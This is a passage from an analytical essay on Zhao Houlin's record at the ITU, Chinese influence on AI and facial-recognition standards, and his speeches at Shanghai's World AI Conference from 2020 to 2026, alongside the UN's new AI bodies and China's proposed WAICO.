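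The facial recognition draft never became a standard. ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017), which appears to be the record of the same draft, lists it as entering the work programme in November 2017. In March 2020, three months after the newspaper report, the draft moved to the slower approval route for standards with regulatory implications. In April 2021, members agreed to stop work on it. The record includes no reason, but the timing suggests that outside scrutiny had an effect.

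Other surveillance standards did pass. ITU's *Requirements for big data enhanced visual surveillance services* (2019) went from final review to approval in less than seven weeks in spring 2019. Members approved a more general standard, ITU's *Requirements and service description for video surveillance* (2019), two days before the Financial Times published its article. Approval does not show who wrote these standards or whether they had the same faults. Chinese organizations also stayed involved. In the month when work on the facial recognition draft stopped, China Telecom and a Beijing university submitted a video surveillance proposal to the ITU, *Proposal to initiate a new work item on security requirements* (2021).

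### How much influence China had

Schaefer and Pletka, writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, make the broadest case that China was dominating the ITU. They report that China submitted 830 technical specifications for wired communications in 2019, more than the next three countries combined. China also sent the largest delegations to study groups, and Beijing subsidized its companies' participation and, they say, told them how to vote. However, the number of submissions does not show how many succeeded. Some of the figures also come from 3GPP, a separate industry partnership that writes specifications for mobile networks, so they are evidence of China's influence in telecommunications generally and only indirect evidence of its power at the ITU.

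A proposal unrelated to AI is a better test of Chinese influence at the ITU. In September 2019 Huawei, two Chinese operators and China's industry ministry asked the ITU to study "New IP", a replacement for the basic protocols of the internet. According to Wouters in *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*, Britain, the EU and its member states objected because they saw no evidence that existing standards bodies were failing, preferred forums open to everyone, and feared that the plan would split the internet into locally controlled networks.

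The proposal failed. Although ITIF criticizes both China and the ITU, it concluded that China had often been ineffective there because it struggled to win broad support and often made weak submissions. It also noted that the United States acted late, after warnings from industry representatives. The need for other members' agreement is therefore a safeguard only if those members are paying attention. ITIF thought the ITU made this harder by keeping drafts from the public and denying companies a formal vote.

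ITIF's other defence is that standards are voluntary. If the ITU adopted a standard for ethnic profiling, the United States or Britain could refuse to use it, and companies would have little reason to follow a standard that major markets rejected. This is more reassuring for Americans and Britons than for people whose government wants the technology. Such a government does not need the ITU's permission, however. Uganda bought facial recognition cameras from Huawei before the ITU draft was finished. The trade was growing without an ITU standard, though one might have made similar purchases easier to justify.

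Defenders of the ITU also say that nationality matters little among engineers. UKTIN's *ITU International Telecommunication Union*, a guide from a British telecommunications network, says that in fields such as optics, technical merit matters much more than any "country position". This is plausible for optical fibre, where tests can show whether a cable carries the signal, but less convincing for facial recognition, because whether to record a person's race is not an engineering question.

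### Zhao, Huawei and impartiality

The case against Zhao himself rests largely on his public statements. In April 2019 the United States was urging its allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, arguing that China could use the company's equipment for spying. In the Reuters report *Huawei allegations driven by politics not evidence*, Miles (2019) quotes Zhao as saying that "up to now there is no proof so far". Zhao wanted Huawei to have equal opportunities to bid. He said that people could accuse the company if they later found something wrong, but that blacklisting it without evidence was "not fair". He added that phone companies had their own reasons to choose secure equipment, since they would otherwise face trouble from regulators and customers.

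Zhao's demand for proof is a reasonable standard for punishing a company but a weaker one for choosing a supplier, because spying can be hard to detect and replacing a national network afterwards is expensive. Schaefer, Cheng and Kitchen (2020), in *Chinese Leadership Corrupts Another U.N. Organization*, argued that the danger lay in Chinese laws requiring companies to give the state access to data, which Zhao's demand did not address. They also accused him of dismissing American concerns as a "loser's attitude", but they seem to have been mistaken, because Miles attributes that phrase to Huawei.

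Schaefer and colleagues had a stronger case when they criticised Zhao's praise for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. They quote his 2019 description of it as "an express train" that lets those who board it develop along with China. ITU officials swear to act only in the agency's interest and to take no instructions from governments, and the critics thought he had broken this oath. His words sound more like a Chinese official's than an international civil servant's, but praise is not evidence that he took instructions. The ITU wanted more networks in poor countries, so it had its own reasons to welcome a government that would pay for them.

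Zhao came closest to answering the critics in an interview that same month. "Our job is to develop standards and they will be the same for everyone," he said in The National's *UN's ITU says no evidence Huawei 5G equipment poses security concerns*. As a candidate the year before, he had called transparency and fairness the key to building consensus. Neither remark addresses the critics' point that a standard can apply equally to everyone and still suit the companies that wrote it.

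None of these statements concerned an AI standard, and there is no good evidence that Zhao intervened in one. The facial recognition draft belonged to a study group that Lee's bureau supported, and the Secretary-General has no vote there. The problem also predates Zhao's time as Secretary-General. In 2012, when Hamadoun Touré of Mali led the ITU and Zhao was his deputy, it approved a standard for inspecting internet traffic that included an option to examine encrypted data.

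Zhao's British deputy, Malcolm Johnson, told a conference in Wuzhen that China needed "a voice" at the AI for Good summit. In *WIC2019*, Johnson (2019) invited more Chinese companies to Geneva and welcomed China's strong backing for the new focus group on automated driving. Courting Chinese participation was evidently normal for the ITU's leaders, regardless of their nationality.

Schaefer and Pletka claim that Zhao increased the number of Chinese staff and strengthened the ITU's formal ties with Beijing. This is the most direct link to Zhao, since both were partly within his power. These changes could have made Chinese proposals more welcome, but the idea that a friendlier secretariat led to a particular AI standard is an inference that relies heavily on his nationality.

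Chinese organizations have remained active in the ITU under Zhao's American successor, Doreen Bogdan-Martin. In July 2025, Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standardization bureau, told a forum at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that 69 Chinese organizations were contributing to the ITU's standards work (Zheng, 2025, *Intl experts convene to align AI standards during WAIC 2025*). This suggests that Chinese participation did not depend on having a Chinese Secretary-General, but whether it has grown is unclear without a comparable count from Zhao's years.

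In Seoul in December 2025, the ITU agreed to cooperate on AI standards with the two other main international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). This could reduce the duplication that ITIF had complained about. The three also promised to pay more attention to how standards affect human rights. Six years earlier, Ansari had found almost no human rights specialists in the ITU's meetings.

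## Speeches in Shanghai and work after office, 2020 to 2026

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), where Jamoussi gave his count of Chinese organizations, has taken place in Shanghai every year since 2018 with the Chinese government's backing. It began as a tool of industrial policy. China had published a national AI plan in 2017, and Shanghai's officials wanted an event to draw companies and researchers to the city.

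In *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, Thome (2026) described how diplomacy gradually took up more of the conference's programme. In 2019 the best-known session was a debate between Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and Elon Musk. In 2024 the conference issued a declaration on AI governance, and in 2025 China used it to publish a 13-point action plan and propose a new international organization. Xi Jinping attended in person for the first time in July 2026. The president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and António Guterres also spoke at the opening. Thome noted that the prominent Western technologists and former officials who had attended in earlier years were absent.

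The trade fair continues. China Daily counted 72,000 guests in 2018. Its article *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports more than 400,000 visitors and $3 billion in intended purchases for 2026.

Zhao has two known speeches at WAIC, six years apart. He gave the first as head of the ITU and the second in retirement.

### The video address of 2020

On 9 July 2020, Zhao spoke by video at the opening of the conference, which had moved online because of the pandemic. The Paper, a Shanghai news site, published the fullest report of his speech. Zhao called AI research an important driver of social change and said there was general agreement on speeding it up. He expected AI, combined with 5G, connected devices and big data, to bring the next round of innovation. He also said that developing countries were supporting AI research, and credited small companies around the world with many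 of the new ideas.

Zhao placed China among the leading countries in developing and using AI, which was polite to his hosts but also hard to dispute. His claim that everyone agreed on going faster was weaker, since several UN officials had urged caution at his own first summit.

Most of the rest of the address was about exchange. China Daily's *Quotable quotes from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2020) quotes him calling closer cooperation between Chinese and foreign researchers "a common expectation". He praised Shanghai for providing a place to meet, and invited its experts to join the ITU's work on smart cities, transport, health and finance. Neither report of the address records him mentioning any risk of AI or the Chinese facial recognition draft, which was still on the ITU's work programme. He had mentioned bias and job losses when he opened the Geneva summit the year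 before, though a short greeting to a trade fair is a less obvious place for warnings.

### Posts and remarks after 2022

Zhao's known posts since leaving the ITU are with Chinese institutions. He is honorary chairman of the China Institute of Communications, a professional society for telecommunications. He has spoken repeatedly at events of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organization, and received one of its awards for 2024, according to China Daily's *Zhao Houlin* (2025). The organization's founders include Alibaba, Tencent and two Chinese internet agencies, as well as the GSMA, the worldwide association of mobile phone operators.

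Zhao made his most substantial remarks on AI from this period at a forum the organization held in Barcelona in March 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had recently released a model that performed about as well as the leading American ones at a much lower cost. As China Daily (2025) paraphrased him, Zhao argued that ethics and broad access mattered more than the most powerful computers. He wanted governments to treat computing power as a public good, an idea close to the "shared resource" he had asked for in 2019. He also warned that unregulated growth in computing could waste resources and energy and hold back progress in the long run. This warning was more specific than most he gave in office, although the newspaper did not report what regulation he had in mind.

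According to China Daily, Zhao said in the same speech that Guterres had stressed AI early in his term and that the ITU launched the AI for Good summit in response. That order of events is probably wrong, because the discussions that led to the summit began in 2016, before Guterres took office. Guterres's interest more likely helped Zhao win other UN agencies' support for an event already in preparation.

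In July 2025 Zhao told China Daily (*Zhao Houlin*, 2025) that fragmentation, geopolitics and the digital divide were still problems online, and that the answer was an open and inclusive platform. He recommended the World Internet Conference, having said much the same about the ITU when he was in office. He added that China could share its development experience with poorer countries. The World Internet Conference has a weaker claim to neutrality than the ITU, given who founded it and where it is based.

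That November, at the organization's summit in Wuzhen, Zhao spoke about young people and the 2.6 billion people who still lacked internet access. On 11 November he visited the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai that opened at WAIC 2025 with support from national and city authorities. According to CGAIG's summary, *Former ITU Secretary-General Mr. Zhao Houlin Visits the Center* (2025), he told its researchers about the ITU's history with AI and argued that governments should govern AI together with companies, researchers and other groups, within the UN framework. The summary mentions that he described "feasible paths" to this but does not list them.

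CGAIG later made him co-chair of its International Advisory Board with Nicholas Dirks, president of the New York Academy of Sciences. The board first met on 18 July 2026, in private, and discussed the centre's long-term plans, international partnerships and training of specialists. The board advises a research centre, so the post lets Zhao contribute to Chinese academic debate on AI governance but gives him no formal role in making policy.

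### "Connectivity, Standards, and Partnership"

The day before that meeting, Zhao gave a keynote at CGAIG's forum at WAIC, which Alibaba's cloud division helped to organize. No full text appears to be public. The longest account is an article in the Chinese trade newspaper People's Posts and Telecommunications News, published in English by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance as *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026). The host's report, *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026), covers the speech in one sentence. Both paraphrase Zhao, so they are more reliable for his ideas than for his exact words.

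Zhao began by saying that governance should build trust for innovation, establish safeguards for development, and create conditions for cooperation. In English, "safeguards for development" could mean protecting people while AI develops or protecting development itself. Governance supports innovation in all three aims, and the newspaper does not report Zhao discussing what should happen when a safeguard would slow or stop a product.

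He then organized his proposals around connectivity, standards and partnership, and gave the most detail on connectivity. Zhao asked for more investment in broadband, electricity, public digital infrastructure and computing, including "edge" computing, which processes data close to the people using it instead of in a distant data centre. He also wanted more training so that teachers, health workers, farmers, small businesses and young people could use AI. The mention of electricity is welcome, because broadband alone would not have helped the clinics without power that Margaret Chan described in 2017. But Zhao is not reported as saying how much this would cost or who should pay.

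He argued that open standards could build trust across borders and between different companies' systems, which was a new emphasis in his remarks on AI. The argument is strongest for compatibility. Trust in AI also depends on whether a system is safe and fair, and a standard helps with that only if it covers safety and fairness and someone checks that products comply.

Zhao used "partnership" to mean turning shared commitments on governance into results for development. He said developing countries should take part in innovation, help write the rules and benefit equally, rather than just consume technology, receive rules and bear risks.

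The ITU's fast-track approvals show that a formal right to comment is of limited use to a ministry with few engineers. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, an AI researcher from Senegal, addressed this problem more directly at the same forum, arguing that fair talks between unequal countries require strengthening the poorer countries' ability to negotiate. Chuor Porchourng of the Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology pointed to cultural bias in training data and the difficulty of producing good local content. Better connectivity would not fix either problem.

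Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, was also more practical than Zhao. He suggested collecting what developing countries had learned from building data centres to help others set budgets and choose suppliers. Armin Grunwald, who heads the German parliament's office of technology assessment, wanted to keep commercial interests from dominating AI. Zhao had not raised that concern in 2017, and neither account mentions him raising it in 2026.

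### How his position changed

In 2020 Zhao had spoken about accelerating research and about China's place at the forefront. In 2026 he spoke about who takes part in governing AI and who bears the risk, and neither account includes praise for China's technology. Part of the difference comes from the occasion, since he was greeting a technology fair in 2020 and addressing a governance forum in 2026. AI had also become far more capable and more widely used by then. His underlying concerns changed less, as both speeches dealt with wider access and international exchange, which had also been themes of his years at the ITU.

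Zhao agreed with much of what Xi and Guterres had said at the conference's opening that morning. All three wanted help for developing countries and closer coordination of technical standards. Zhao's remark about rules resembles Guterres's statement in *Secretary-General* (2026) that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

Guterres and Zhao differed more in what they asked for or offered. Guterres wanted AI companies to disclose their full environmental footprint and run on renewable energy by 2030, and said that no AI system should reach a child before it has been proved safe. He also called for protecting human rights and keeping life-and-death decisions under human control. The accounts of Zhao's speech include nothing as specific.

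According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and said China would enable 30 countries to use MAZU, its AI weather-warning system. He wanted laws, monitoring and emergency plans to keep AI under human control. He also objected to countries "overstretching the national security concept", presumably referring to American restrictions on Chinese technology. In 2019, Zhao had made a related complaint about the treatment of Huawei, but there is no sign that he repeated it in Shanghai.

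### The UN's new bodies

By the time Zhao spoke, the UN had created much of what he had argued for in office, although Guterres had postponed an advisory committee in 2017. The Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments the General Assembly adopted, called for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. An Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supplies the Dialogue with evidence.

The panel is the UN's attempt to build the "common understanding" that Zhao wanted before rules. NewPages' *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected* quotes Guterres calling the appointment of its members "a foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI". A panel of experts is better suited to this task than a summit, where sponsors and start-ups compete for attention, but its members' ties to industry will matter for the same reason such ties did in Geneva. One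 of the two Chinese members, for example, founded Alibaba Cloud.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The ITU's invitation, *人工智能治理全球对话及人工智能向善和WSIS论坛* (2026), described a platform where governments and others could discuss cooperation and share what had worked. The ITU coordinated the meeting with UNESCO, in a joint secretariat that also included Guterres's office and the UN's office for digital technology. That year's AI for Good summit opened in the same exhibition centre on the Dialogue's second day. Bogdan-Martin (2026), in *Together for AI for Good*, told the summit that leaders from more than 160 countries had taken part.

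This is close to the neutral platform Zhao had been describing since 2017, with a mandate from the General Assembly that his summit never had. It has the same limit, because it is meant for discussion, not for negotiating binding rules. The ITU is one of four organizers, which supports Zhao's claim that no single agency can cover AI but gives less support to his hopes for the ITU in particular.

A third initiative, on skills, is a network of AI training and research centres. Fudan University reported that representatives of 19 countries and organizations signed the network's framework with UN support, and that CGAIG is a founding member. Guterres said in Shanghai that more than 20 countries had nominated centres, and that he would soon propose a Global Fund for AI. The fund could pay for some of the investment Zhao wants if governments and companies contribute to it.

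### The ITU's decisions in Doha

ITU members took up AI again at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha in November 2026. They re-elected Bogdan-Martin with 164 of 173 votes, according to *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general* (Pham, 2026). On 27 November, the last day of the conference, the ITU announced a consensus on AI and other subjects.

CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* lists AI standards for security and interoperability as one priority, and technical training in developing countries as another. Both fit the narrow mandate of 2022 and two of Zhao's three themes. Of the 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the conference's Final Acts. The ITU restricted the provisional text to authorized users, so it is unclear from the public record whether members gave the agency any more authority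 over AI than they did in Bucharest.

The old argument over the ITU's reach continued. Before the conference, some members proposed giving it a larger role in running the internet. The Internet Society, a non-profit group, opposed the proposals because other technical bodies already do that work. According to CircleID, the closing announcement did not explain how members had settled the question.

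### WAICO and the UN

On 16 July 2026, the day before WAIC opened, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Its stated purpose is to help developing countries build, use and govern AI. Xi called it China's answer to a call from the Global South.

WAICO could compete with the UN because their tasks overlap. The UN already has a dialogue on AI governance and a training network, and the ITU writes standards. A government with few AI specialists would have to divide them between Geneva and Shanghai, and a government unhappy with a discussion in one city could take the matter to the other. China would also have more influence over an organization it proposed and hosts than over a UN meeting of more than 160 countries. Thome saw the 2026 conference as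 part of Beijing's pitch for an alternative, non-Western order. She did not claim that WAICO itself was a rival to the UN, and noted that little was known about it.

China replies that WAICO will support the UN. The official conference statement, published by Jiemian as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), backs the UN's "central role", the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel, and expresses concern about fragmented governance. It promises that WAICO will follow the UN Charter, admit any country and stay in contact with other international organizations. Guterres called WAICO the "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi launched in 2023, and did not treat it as a threat.

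State media had been less careful a year earlier. A commentary by the broadcaster CGTN (2025) called WAICO "complementary, not contradictory", but it also listed the UN's advisory body on AI among earlier efforts that were "partial and often exclusionary". This criticism supports replacing the UN's work as much as adding to it. The official promises are more reassuring, but they leave open what WAICO will do when its members and the UN's disagree, and whether it will write its own standards.

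Zhao does not seem to have taken a public position on WAICO. Neither account of his speech mentions it, and he is not among the five forum participants whose reactions appear in CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026). One of the five, Golestan Sally Radwan of the UN Environment Programme, said her agency hoped for an invitation, since WAICO was so far "mainly between countries". At Fudan, Zhao had recommended that companies and researchers take part alongside governments inside the UN framework, an arrangement that looks more like the Global Dialogue than WAICO. But he had also recommended the World Internet Conference, which is based in Beijing and outside the UN, so he may see no conflict between the Global Dialogue and WAICO.
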